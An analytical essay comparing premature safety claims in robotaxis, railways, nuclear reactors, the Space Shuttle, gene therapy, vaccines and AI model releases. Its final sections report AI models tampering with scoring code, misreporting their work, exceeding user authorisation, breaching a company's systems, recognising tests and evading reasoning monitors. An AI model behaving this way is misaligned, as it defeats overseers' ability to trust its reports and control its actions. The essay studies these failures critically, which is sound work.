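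Waymo opened a driverless service to the Phoenix public in October 2020. That month it published data on 6.1 million miles driven with a human ready to take over and 65,000 miles without one. It listed 47 collisions and other contacts, 29 of which came from simulations estimating what the car would have hit if the human had not taken control. Alphabet's patient funding had given Waymo better evidence than most rivals had, but not enough to show that its cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

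The much larger body of crash data that now favours Waymo came later, as did several recalls, all of them software updates. Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two had hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed, and 672 that June after one hit a utility pole. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 over collisions with gates and chains. The number of cars recalled rose mainly because the fleet was growing.

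In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they had been driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district counted about 20 such incidents, some of them after Waymo had updated the software, and asked the company to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the day, but Waymo kept operating. In January 2026, the NTSB opened its own investigation, and NHTSA opened another after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

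Waymo could point to its good overall injury record as a reason to keep driving. But one would not expect the most patient company in the industry to continue during school hours with a known fault. By then Waymo also had more outside investors to satisfy. It raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 and, in February 2026, another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Its service grew much faster in these years than before, which is consistent with both investor pressure and Waymo finally having the evidence to justify expanding.

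### Does ownership explain the timing?

The table lists Cruise twice because its conduct changed so much.

| Developer | Who controlled the money | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Loss-making parent, not yet listed | Service in Arizona by December 2018 | Fatal test crash in March 2018, no service |
| Cruise, 2017–2019 | GM, SoftBank and others | Launch in 2019 | Delayed for more testing |
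| Cruise, 2022–2023 | Mainly GM | Two more cities in 90 days, $1 billion in revenue by 2025 | Rapid expansion, permit suspended in October 2023 |
| TuSimple | Public shareholders | Run with nobody aboard by the end of 2021 | Done on 22 December, with an escort |
| Aurora | Public shareholders | Launch in late 2023 | Launched in spring 2025, observer back within weeks |
| Waymo | Alphabet, increasingly with outside investors | Driverless service in 2018 | Human drivers in 2018, driverless public service in 2020 |

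Ownership alone doesn't explain which companies rushed and which waited. TuSimple and Aurora both had public shareholders, but TuSimple met its target date while Aurora postponed its own more than once. Cruise, like Waymo, had a large parent company, but it expanded quickly on limited evidence. Cruise was under GM's control both when it delayed its launch in 2019 and when it rushed in 2023.

Comparing Cruise's two periods is more useful than comparing any two companies, because the owner and the city stayed the same. The chief executive, the size of the revenue targets and the money at stake changed, and the technology had also improved. Investor pressure is a plausible part of the explanation for the difference between the periods, but so is Vogt's own motivation. He regularly reminded employees how many people die in road accidents, and he may have pushed just as hard without a revenue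 target.

Cruise and Waymo can also be compared in San Francisco, where they had the same regulators. In August 2023 the state utilities commission allowed both companies, on the same day, to charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, while Waymo kept expanding. Regulation can't explain this difference, but the quality of the two systems might.

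Competition could explain several of these cases about as well as investor pressure does. Uber's engineers knew they were far behind Waymo. GM boasted to shareholders that it was "a clear leader" in autonomous vehicles, and Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco while Waymo's rides there were still free and had safety drivers. Whether behind or ahead, a company might have hurried even if it had never given investors a launch date.

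Regulation did matter in other cases. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors in the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test vehicle, and TuSimple made its driverless truck run in the same state. Aurora launched in Texas, which required little paperwork. California required permits, so it could stop Cruise's driverless operations by suspending the company's permits.

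Waymo's slow start is the best evidence that investors' patience leads to later and better-supported safety claims. However, Waymo had been working on the problem since 2009, six years before Uber set up its unit, and its cars needed far less help. Alphabet's patience may have improved the technology, or Alphabet may have stayed patient because the technology was already working well. Five companies that also differed in leaders, vehicles and regulators are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

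## Railways, reactors, the Space Shuttle and gene therapy

This section extends the comparison from five developers of self-driving vehicles to older technologies. One of these technologies, the Space Shuttle, belonged to a government agency with no shareholders, which helps to separate the effect of public promises from the effect of share prices.

### Why investors speculate on some inventions

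In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 to find out why investors speculated on some and ignored others. Earlier researchers had mostly studied only the bubbles, which Goldfarb and Kirsch compare to studying only the racehorses that won the Triple Crown. If the winners ate more oats than vegetables, a trainer can't tell whether the diet mattered without checking what the losers ate.

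They found four conditions that made speculation more likely. People were unsure how anyone would make money from the technology. Investors could buy shares in "pure plays", companies that depended almost entirely on the technology. A persuasive story gave many people the same hopes, often after a public event such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic. And inexperienced investors had money to spend and an easy way into the market.

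Radio met these conditions in the 1920s, when nobody knew whether the profits would come from making sets, making transmitters or broadcasting. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, although it dramatically improved the health of diabetic children.

Electric street lighting shows how much investors' behavior depends on the market where they trade. Charles Brush lit a Cleveland square with twelve arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares, which were hard to trade. In London, small investors could trade cheaply and had two weeks to pay. They and others put £7 million into British electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. That May, shares in the company selling Brush's system in Britain lost £600,000 in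 value in three days.

Part of this theory is true by definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "bubble" only if many novices had invested and an identifiable story had spread, so every bubble must meet two of the four conditions. The theory is more informative about price swings in general. They tested it on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, and say that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), from their university, was less careful and claimed that the four conditions help to separate speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance".

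Sensible investors might also produce what looks like a bubble. In the model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006), investors are learning how productive a new technology is, and the apparent bubble is visible only afterwards.

None of this research measured safety, but it suggests that the pressure for an early safety claim should be strongest at pure plays and at companies with novice investors. A pure play has no other business to show its investors when a launch is late, and novice investors may struggle to tell a sensible delay from a failing project. Aurora and TuSimple were pure plays, while Waymo's parent was not.

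### Railway inspectors who could say no

All four conditions were present in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. In 1846 alone, Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new line and allowed companies to raise £132.6 million to build it, according to Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*. By 1849 the boom was over. Parliament authorised 16 miles that year, and ordinary shares paid an average dividend of only 1.88%. Shareholders had paid for thousands of miles of track that would earn nothing until trains ran on it.

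Under the *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book), a railway company had to give a month's notice before opening a line, and ten days' written notice of the date when the line would be "sufficiently completed for the safe conveyance of passengers". A government inspector then examined the line. If the inspector reported that opening it would endanger the public, the government could postpone the opening for up to a month, and could do so again after each further bad report. The inspector had to state the grounds, and the company had to receive a copy of the report.

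The fine for opening anyway was £20 a day. In 1849 an average 12-mile stretch of railway earned about £70 a day, or £40 after running costs, so a company could have paid the fine and still made money.

The government postponed 11 railway openings in 1848 and 42 in 1849, according to The Spectator's *The Report of her Majesty's Commissioners of Railways, for 1849*. The magazine blamed the companies, which it said were declaring unsafe lines ready out of "a desire to increase mileage". This is close to the argument that expectations lead companies to declare products safe earlier than they otherwise would.

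Another possible explanation for the figures is that the inspectors became stricter. According to Hansard, Lord Redesdale complained in the House of Lords in June 1848 that the board supervising the railways was so inactive that people hardly remembered it existed. Galton's report lists 39 stretches of line that the government postponed in 1858, when there was no mania. Companies were building far less by then, so the rate had risen from roughly one postponement for every 100 miles opened in 1848 to five in 1849 and nine in 1858. The counts may not be exactly comparable, but if investors' excitement had been the main cause, the rate should have fallen after the boom.

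The Belfast and County Down Railway was one of the 1858 cases, and its letters appear in Tyler's *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*. On 18 June the company gave notice that its 12-mile extension to Ballynahinch would be ready for inspection. Five days later its chief engineer went over the line, found the work less advanced than he had expected, and had the notice withdrawn. Captain Tyler inspected the line anyway and found that signals, fences and crossing gates were missing, and that in places the rock stood too close to passing carriages.

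A second inspector came in July and found much of this still undone. He also found that the company had confused two neighbouring roads, building a bridge at the one where Parliament had allowed a level crossing and a level crossing at the other, where Parliament had not allowed one. The government postponed the opening on 17 July and again on 13 August. An inspector judged the works safe on 30 August, and on 8 September the government allowed the line to open, with only one engine running at a time and a bridge to be built later at the second road.

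The evidence came about ten weeks after the claim. Nothing in the letters suggests that the company was hiding danger, and its own engineer was the first to object. The company had been too optimistic, but its mistake was easy to correct because the law required an inspection before passengers could travel.

It is harder to show that the postponements saved lives. The Spectator reported that accidents beyond passengers' control fell by a third in 1849, although passenger numbers rose by 10%. But nearly all passengers travelled on lines that were already open, so keeping a few dozen new lines closed can explain little of the improvement.

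### The reactor study and its summary

American electricity companies began ordering nuclear reactors in large numbers after December 1963, when a New Jersey utility chose one for Oyster Creek, saying it would be cheaper than coal. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Utilities took the prices as a sign that nuclear power was commercially ready, and ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest utilities, called the surge in orders the "great bandwagon market". Orders boomed more than share prices did, since both manufacturers sold many other products.

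The new reactors were several times as large as any then running, and their safety depended heavily on emergency cooling. If a main pipe burst, pumps had to flood the core before it melted. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and licensed it, relied mainly on calculations to show that this would work. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped before it reached the simulated core. The AEC held long hearings and tightened its rules. The first such test on a working reactor took place in December 1978, in a reactor built for the purpose, when utilities were already running about 70 commercial reactors.

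Regulators had therefore accepted the emergency cooling years before the best evidence for it existed. The test reactor's results were later reassuring, and engineers had built large safety margins into their calculations because they lacked such evidence. But a utility that had ordered a plant in 1966 needed a licence long before 1978, and nobody had arranged for the tests to be done before licensing.

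In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely a serious accident was. Reactors had not run long enough to estimate this by counting accidents. Even by early 1979, American commercial reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years. Under the formula for event-free driving, 500 reactor-years without a meltdown would rule out only meltdown rates above about one in 170 per reactor per year.

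Rasmussen's team instead worked through chains of failures. To use invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the core melts once in 100,000 years. Multiplying the figures this way is valid only if the failures are independent, and a single fire or careless worker can cause both. In March 1975, between the draft report and the final one, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a cable fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

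The team put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The report ran to thousands of pages, so most people read only the executive summary. The summary said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. This comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident, but the main report predicted tens of thousands of later cancer deaths in the worst case it considered. Supporters of nuclear power quoted the reassuring figures while Congress was deciding whether to extend the industry's protection from accident claims, which it did in December 1975.

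By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's licensing work, and it asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the Lewis group praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group couldn't tell whether those estimates were too high or too low. It also thought the executive summary described the report poorly and was easy to misuse.

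In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the study's estimate, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in those first 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. The accident counted against that estimate but didn't refute it. It also vindicated some of Rasmussen's work, because the study had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators.

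The summary had by then been in public use for more than three years. The full report included the later cancers and ranges of uncertainty, though the ranges were too narrow. Condensing a long safety report can do a good deal of harm even when the calculations stay the same. The NRC deserves credit for correcting the claim before the accident, when the industry had every reason to prefer the comparison with meteorites.

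### Four test flights

When President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972, NASA expected a first orbital flight in 1978. It hoped eventually to launch about once a week, which would make each flight cheap. Columbia did not make its first flight until April 1981. NASA cut the number of planned test flights from six to four, and the last landed on 4 July 1982. President Reagan met the crew and announced that the Shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next flight.

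This changed how NASA flew the Shuttle. The test flights had carried two astronauts, who had pressure suits and ejection seats. Taking away those protections for the fifth flight was clearly a release decision. That flight carried four people in ordinary flight suits, with the ejection seats disabled, along with two commercial satellites.

Four flights were very little evidence that the Shuttle was safe. Even if every flight had carried a 50% chance of destroying it, the Shuttle would still have had a one in 16 chance of surviving all four. At the usual 95% confidence, four successes rule out only failure rates above 53%. NASA had also tested the parts on the ground, but one was already giving trouble. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets. In December 1982, five months after Reagan's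 announcement, NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

On 28 January 1986, a booster joint failed on the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, and Challenger's seven crew members died. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged that advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

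The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle. Working engineers estimated roughly one in 100, while managers estimated one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

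| Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.025% |

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions over 30 years and lost two Shuttles, or about one for every 68 missions. A retrospective NASA analysis put the risk of losing a Shuttle on an early flight at around one in 10, so even the engineers had underestimated the danger.

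Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they so rarely talked to their engineers. The second explanation is another example of MacKenzie's certainty trough. Feynman couldn't tell which was right, and both could be true.

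No shareholder gained from calling the Shuttle operational, so a stock market isn't necessary for a premature safety claim. The commission found that the country's reliance on the Shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. It had promised launches to satellite owners and the armed forces, and it depended on Congress for money. Thiokol did have shareholders, and it depended on NASA's business. The Shuttle is therefore a good test of whether public promises can lead to premature safety claims without the influence of a share price, but a poor test of whether they can do so without financial pressure of any kind.

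The promise also seems to have affected the label more than the launch dates. NASA had postponed its 1978 launch date by three years while engineers fixed the engines and the heat-resistant tiles. As with Tesla's robotaxis, delay was possible while the problems were visible. After the Shuttle had returned from four flights, the remaining danger was easy to overlook.

### Gene therapy and the size of the benefit

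Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. The first approved trial began in September 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a four-year-old girl whose immune system did not work. By mid-1995 a federal committee had approved 106 trials, and the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field. The NIH director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky whether the money was well spent.

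The panel reported in December 1995 that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy worked. It accused researchers and their sponsors, including universities and government agencies as well as companies, of "overselling" their results. It recommended more basic research, particularly on the viruses used to carry genes into cells.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. The researchers hoped to eventually treat babies who would otherwise die of the severe form. This trial was meant only to find a safe dose, and Gelsinger knew it would not cure him. On 13 September doctors infused a modified cold virus into his liver. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction.

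The Food and Drug Administration found that Gelsinger's ammonia level had exceeded the trial's limit for participants. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions that should have made the researchers stop and consult the agency. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving large doses of a similar virus.

James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded the company Genovo. It paid for about a fifth of the institute's budget and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both held shares in Genovo, and when another company bought it in 2000, Wilson's stake was reportedly worth $13.5 million. Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial, and his colleagues recruited and treated the volunteers. Nobody has shown that the shares caused any particular lapse, and ambition and the wish to save babies could also have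 led to lapses.

The trial had no public deadline, so the promise-requirement cycle explains less here than it does for the Shuttle. The safety claim, made in the consent form and the approvals, was that the risk to a volunteer was acceptable. Some of the evidence against that claim was available before September 1999, and the researchers had not passed all of it on. Poor reporting was common in trials using the same type of virus. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH learned of 691 serious adverse events in these trials. Researchers had reported only 39 of them as promptly as its rules required.

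*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes another way hype can affect such decisions. Regulators weigh risks against expected benefits, so if promoters exaggerate the benefits, a regulator can approve a more dangerous experiment even if nobody understates the danger. Brown's main example is again the British pig-organ research, which involved some of the most severe experiments on monkeys that the law allowed. One member of the regulatory committee told Brown that people had "grossly overestimated" the benefits. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake by weighing a model's risks against cures the model has yet to discover.

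Exaggerated hopes hurt patients too. In a discussion group that Brown helped to run, people with Parkinson's disease said they kept hearing about breakthroughs and then never heard about them again. One man wanted researchers to announce treatments only in medical journals until they were 12 to 18 months from general use.

Gene therapy eventually worked. In 2003 the British government put £10 million into the field and suggested that the first licences might come in five to ten years, even though two children in a French trial had recently developed leukaemia. Brown treats this as another case of official optimism. European regulators licensed their first gene therapy in 2012, within the predicted range, but hardly anyone used it and its maker later withdrew it. American regulators approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. The optimists of 1990 were wrong mainly about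 how long it would take, and the treatments came too late to help the people who had volunteered in the meantime.

### Choosing cases by their endings

People remember Challenger, Three Mile Island and Jesse Gelsinger because of what went wrong, and anyone who looks for hype before a known disaster will nearly always find some. Goldfarb and Kirsch's racehorse example illustrates this problem. NASA's promises would count as a cause of premature safety claims only if such claims were less common in projects without such promises.

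Disasters also prompt the investigations that produce these records. If the true risk had been one in 100, the Shuttle had a 78% chance of surviving its first 25 flights. Had it survived them, there would have been no presidential commission in 1986, and perhaps nobody would have written down the managers' estimate of one in 100,000. The 691 adverse events also came to light after a disaster. Projects that took similar risks without a disaster left far fewer records, so even a careful search for comparisons will miss many of them.

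The Covid-19 vaccines are a better place to look for caution during a boom. In 2020 all four of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions were met: nobody knew which vaccine would work, investors could buy shares in companies with little to sell besides a vaccine, the story was easy to understand, and many people were trading shares for the first time. In May, Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, announced promising antibody results from eight volunteers and raised $1.3 billion by selling shares. Its share price rose about fivefold that year.

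President Trump repeatedly said that a Covid-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November 2020, and Pfizer's chief executive said the company would probably know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. In September, nine vaccine makers publicly pledged not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their products were safe and effective. On 6 October, the Food and Drug Administration published its standard, which required safety data on half of the volunteers for at least two months after their last dose. Pfizer met this requirement in mid-November, applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December.

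The claim followed the evidence, and both came after the election. The regulator had publicly set the standard before the results were known, so nobody could quietly relax it to meet a date. The companies also had less to lose by waiting than a robotaxi developer has. The American government had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses, and a frightening side effect could have put people off vaccines altogether.

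Russia authorised its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people and before the large trial had begun. The government wanted to be first and named the vaccine after the satellite. The large trial later found it about 92% effective. Judged by its timing, the safety claim was as clearly premature as any in this history, but few lists of cautionary tales would include it because the vaccine turned out to work.

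## Testing time and release dates at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have mostly chosen their own testing periods, sometimes after setting the launch date. By contrast, a regulator decided in advance how long Pfizer had to follow its vaccine volunteers.

Critics of hurried testing often compare it with the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The Financial Times later reported that outside testers had about six months with it. But some of the public got GPT-4 early, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had built it into the version of Bing it presented in February 2023. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had also tested an early version in India in 2022, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

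### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date in advance and that the team responsible for catastrophic risks had squeezed its tests into a week. One person told the paper that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to finish the tests but not the best way to do them.

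The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference. Safety staff reportedly worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, which were based on incomplete data and suggested that the model was safe enough. After the launch, a further analysis reportedly found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs.

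OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The report rated persuasion as a "medium" risk, barely above "low", and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model. If the newspaper and the report refer to the same finding, those rules would have allowed the release even with the full analysis complete. But OpenAI didn't have that analysis on 13 May, so it made the claim before it had all the evidence. The reported reason for the launch date was a rival's event, and neither newspaper traced the date to a promise to investors.

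OpenAI had done more than one week of testing in total, and more than 100 outside testers had worked with early versions since March. The company also held back the new voice feature it had demonstrated at the launch. In June it postponed that feature by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content, and a small group of customers received it on 30 July. OpenAI kept its date by limiting what it released, as Waymo did in 2018 and Tesla did in 2025.

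Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned that week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", though he was describing several years rather than this launch in particular.

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One of them called the haste "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

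OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation saves time on existing tests, and by 2025 OpenAI had two more years' worth of tests to reuse, so one would expect testing to take somewhat less time. Automation helps less with the kind of surprise the GPT-4 tester described, because nobody can automate a search for a problem they haven't thought of.

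The same article also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model and released a later one, which a former employee called bad practice. The company said the versions were "basically identical". Waymo's safety board, by contrast, approves one configuration of hardware and software at a time.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had three weeks with o3 before its release on 16 April and described this as a relatively short time. It still found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% to 2% of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its score. A fault that common is hard to miss, but METR would probably have missed one that appeared once in 100,000 attempts, and might have missed it even with six months of testing.

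| Model and release | Testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside testers | About six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team | One week |
| o3, April 2025 | Some staff and outside testers | Less than a week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside testers | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Outside testers | One week or less |
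| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | Three weeks |

This table does not establish a trend, because the testers were doing different jobs and journalists are more likely to hear about a rushed test than an unhurried one. Measuring a trend would require one organisation's access dates for every comparable release, including those nobody complained about.

### What testers can do in three weeks

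Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report the periods for the two Claude models in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They compare such periods with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues write that outside testers with three weeks or less can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and standard attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. These are enough to find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate what the model can do. Testers usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They also can't build much software around the model to help it complete long tasks, so they may underestimate what a determined user could get it to do.

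Suppose a team needs eight working days to build a new test, four to fix the test's mistakes and three to run it. If the team has only five working days, it can only rerun its existing tests, but 20 would let it finish the new test and spend a week investigating odd results. Extra time can also help the developer, because a tester who repeats an alarming result may find that it was a mistake.

Outside testers are limited by access as well as time. Most get "black-box" access, which means they can only send questions and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who receives a refusal may not know whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or is declining to share it. Access to a version that doesn't refuse helps testers tell which is true. Letting testers train the model further, or examine the calculations inside it, can reveal abilities that questioning misses, but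 it also gives them more chances to leak the company's secrets.

Charnock and colleagues list meeting release deadlines as one benefit of short tests for developers, and delayed releases as one drawback of long tests. Long tests also have a technical drawback, because a developer may change its model substantially over 20 business days and the testers could end up evaluating a version that nobody will use. The paper draws on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. It does not measure how many more faults testers find in the fourth week than in the first, which a laboratory would need to know to decide whether a delay is worthwhile.

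### Models that came out before their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It published its first safety report on the model, a short one, on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version at the end of the month. Google's later report found that the model had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the danger threshold.

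Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it publishes these reports when a model becomes generally available. It said it had tested the model beforehand. Much like Tesla's "beta" label, "experimental" let the company give a product to the public while treating the real release as still to come.

In late June 2025 Elon Musk said that his AI company, xAI, would release Grok 4 just after 4 July. xAI launched it on 9 July, a day after an earlier version had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors, criticised xAI for publishing no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not publish results until 20 August, 42 days after the launch, when it also described its filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons.

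OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

When a report comes out late, outsiders can't tell when the company gathered its evidence or whether it rushed. Google and xAI may have had all the evidence they needed on release day and not written it up. Any warning in a late report also reaches users after they've been relying on the model for weeks.

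### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has sometimes delayed a release to do more testing. In July 2025, days before it planned to release an open-weight model, it postponed the release to run more safety tests. It released the model on 5 August. It had good reason to be careful, because a company can't recall a model that anyone can download.

A stronger counter-example came in late September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was meant to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it to Reuters.

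OpenAI's model was more deceptive in tests than the version already on sale and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness" but fell short in keeping to what the user had authorised and in reporting its work. These faults are more serious because OpenAI built the model to do harder tasks with less human help, and a person who doesn't watch an AI agent work has to rely on its report.

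OpenAI abandoned a planned release date after receiving unfavorable evidence before that date. It did so shortly before its developer conference, where a new model would have been convenient to show.

Recent events had made the decision easier. In July, OpenAI's test models, working as agents, had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards after the breach and early evidence that Astra might cross its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*,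 reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain another incident involving a model that its own tests had flagged.

OpenAI had also promised to slow or stop the release of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), made the promise on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, where he wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Less than three weeks later, the company had a model that failed its tests. Van Lente's account of promises turning into requirements fits this episode fairly well, except that this promise was one of caution. Stanciuc describes October as the planned month for GPT-6.1 but mentions no public commitment to it.

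Nobody has published an estimate of what the cancellation cost. OpenAI later wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but that pause covered more than one release. The direct loss was probably modest, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI released a replacement on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than an October launch.

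On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then make the safety decision before customers were waiting for the product. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

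### GPT-6.2 Astra

The dates of an outside test of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, are unusually well documented. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report 14 weekdays later, on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model four days later.

SecureBio made its most important finding in less than a week. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get round that screening. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also runs separate filters. With the filters off, earlier models had refused every request in this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused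 them all. With the normal filters on, every version refused every request.

This supports both parts of what Charnock and colleagues describe. A short test with an existing benchmark caught an obvious weakness, and OpenAI had time to fix it before release. The length of access can also mislead, because SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November, only a week before its final report.

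The report covers biology, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was free of the faults that stopped its predecessor. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own safety report found that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Jain had described a similar fault in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

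Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the laboratories, takes similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI could reply that the fault was milder this time, or that its stricter monitoring made up for it. The highlights Mowshowitz relays compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, and not with GPT-6.1, the one that failed.Rating GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would be necessary to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September. OpenAI did at least disclose the problem on the day of the release, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

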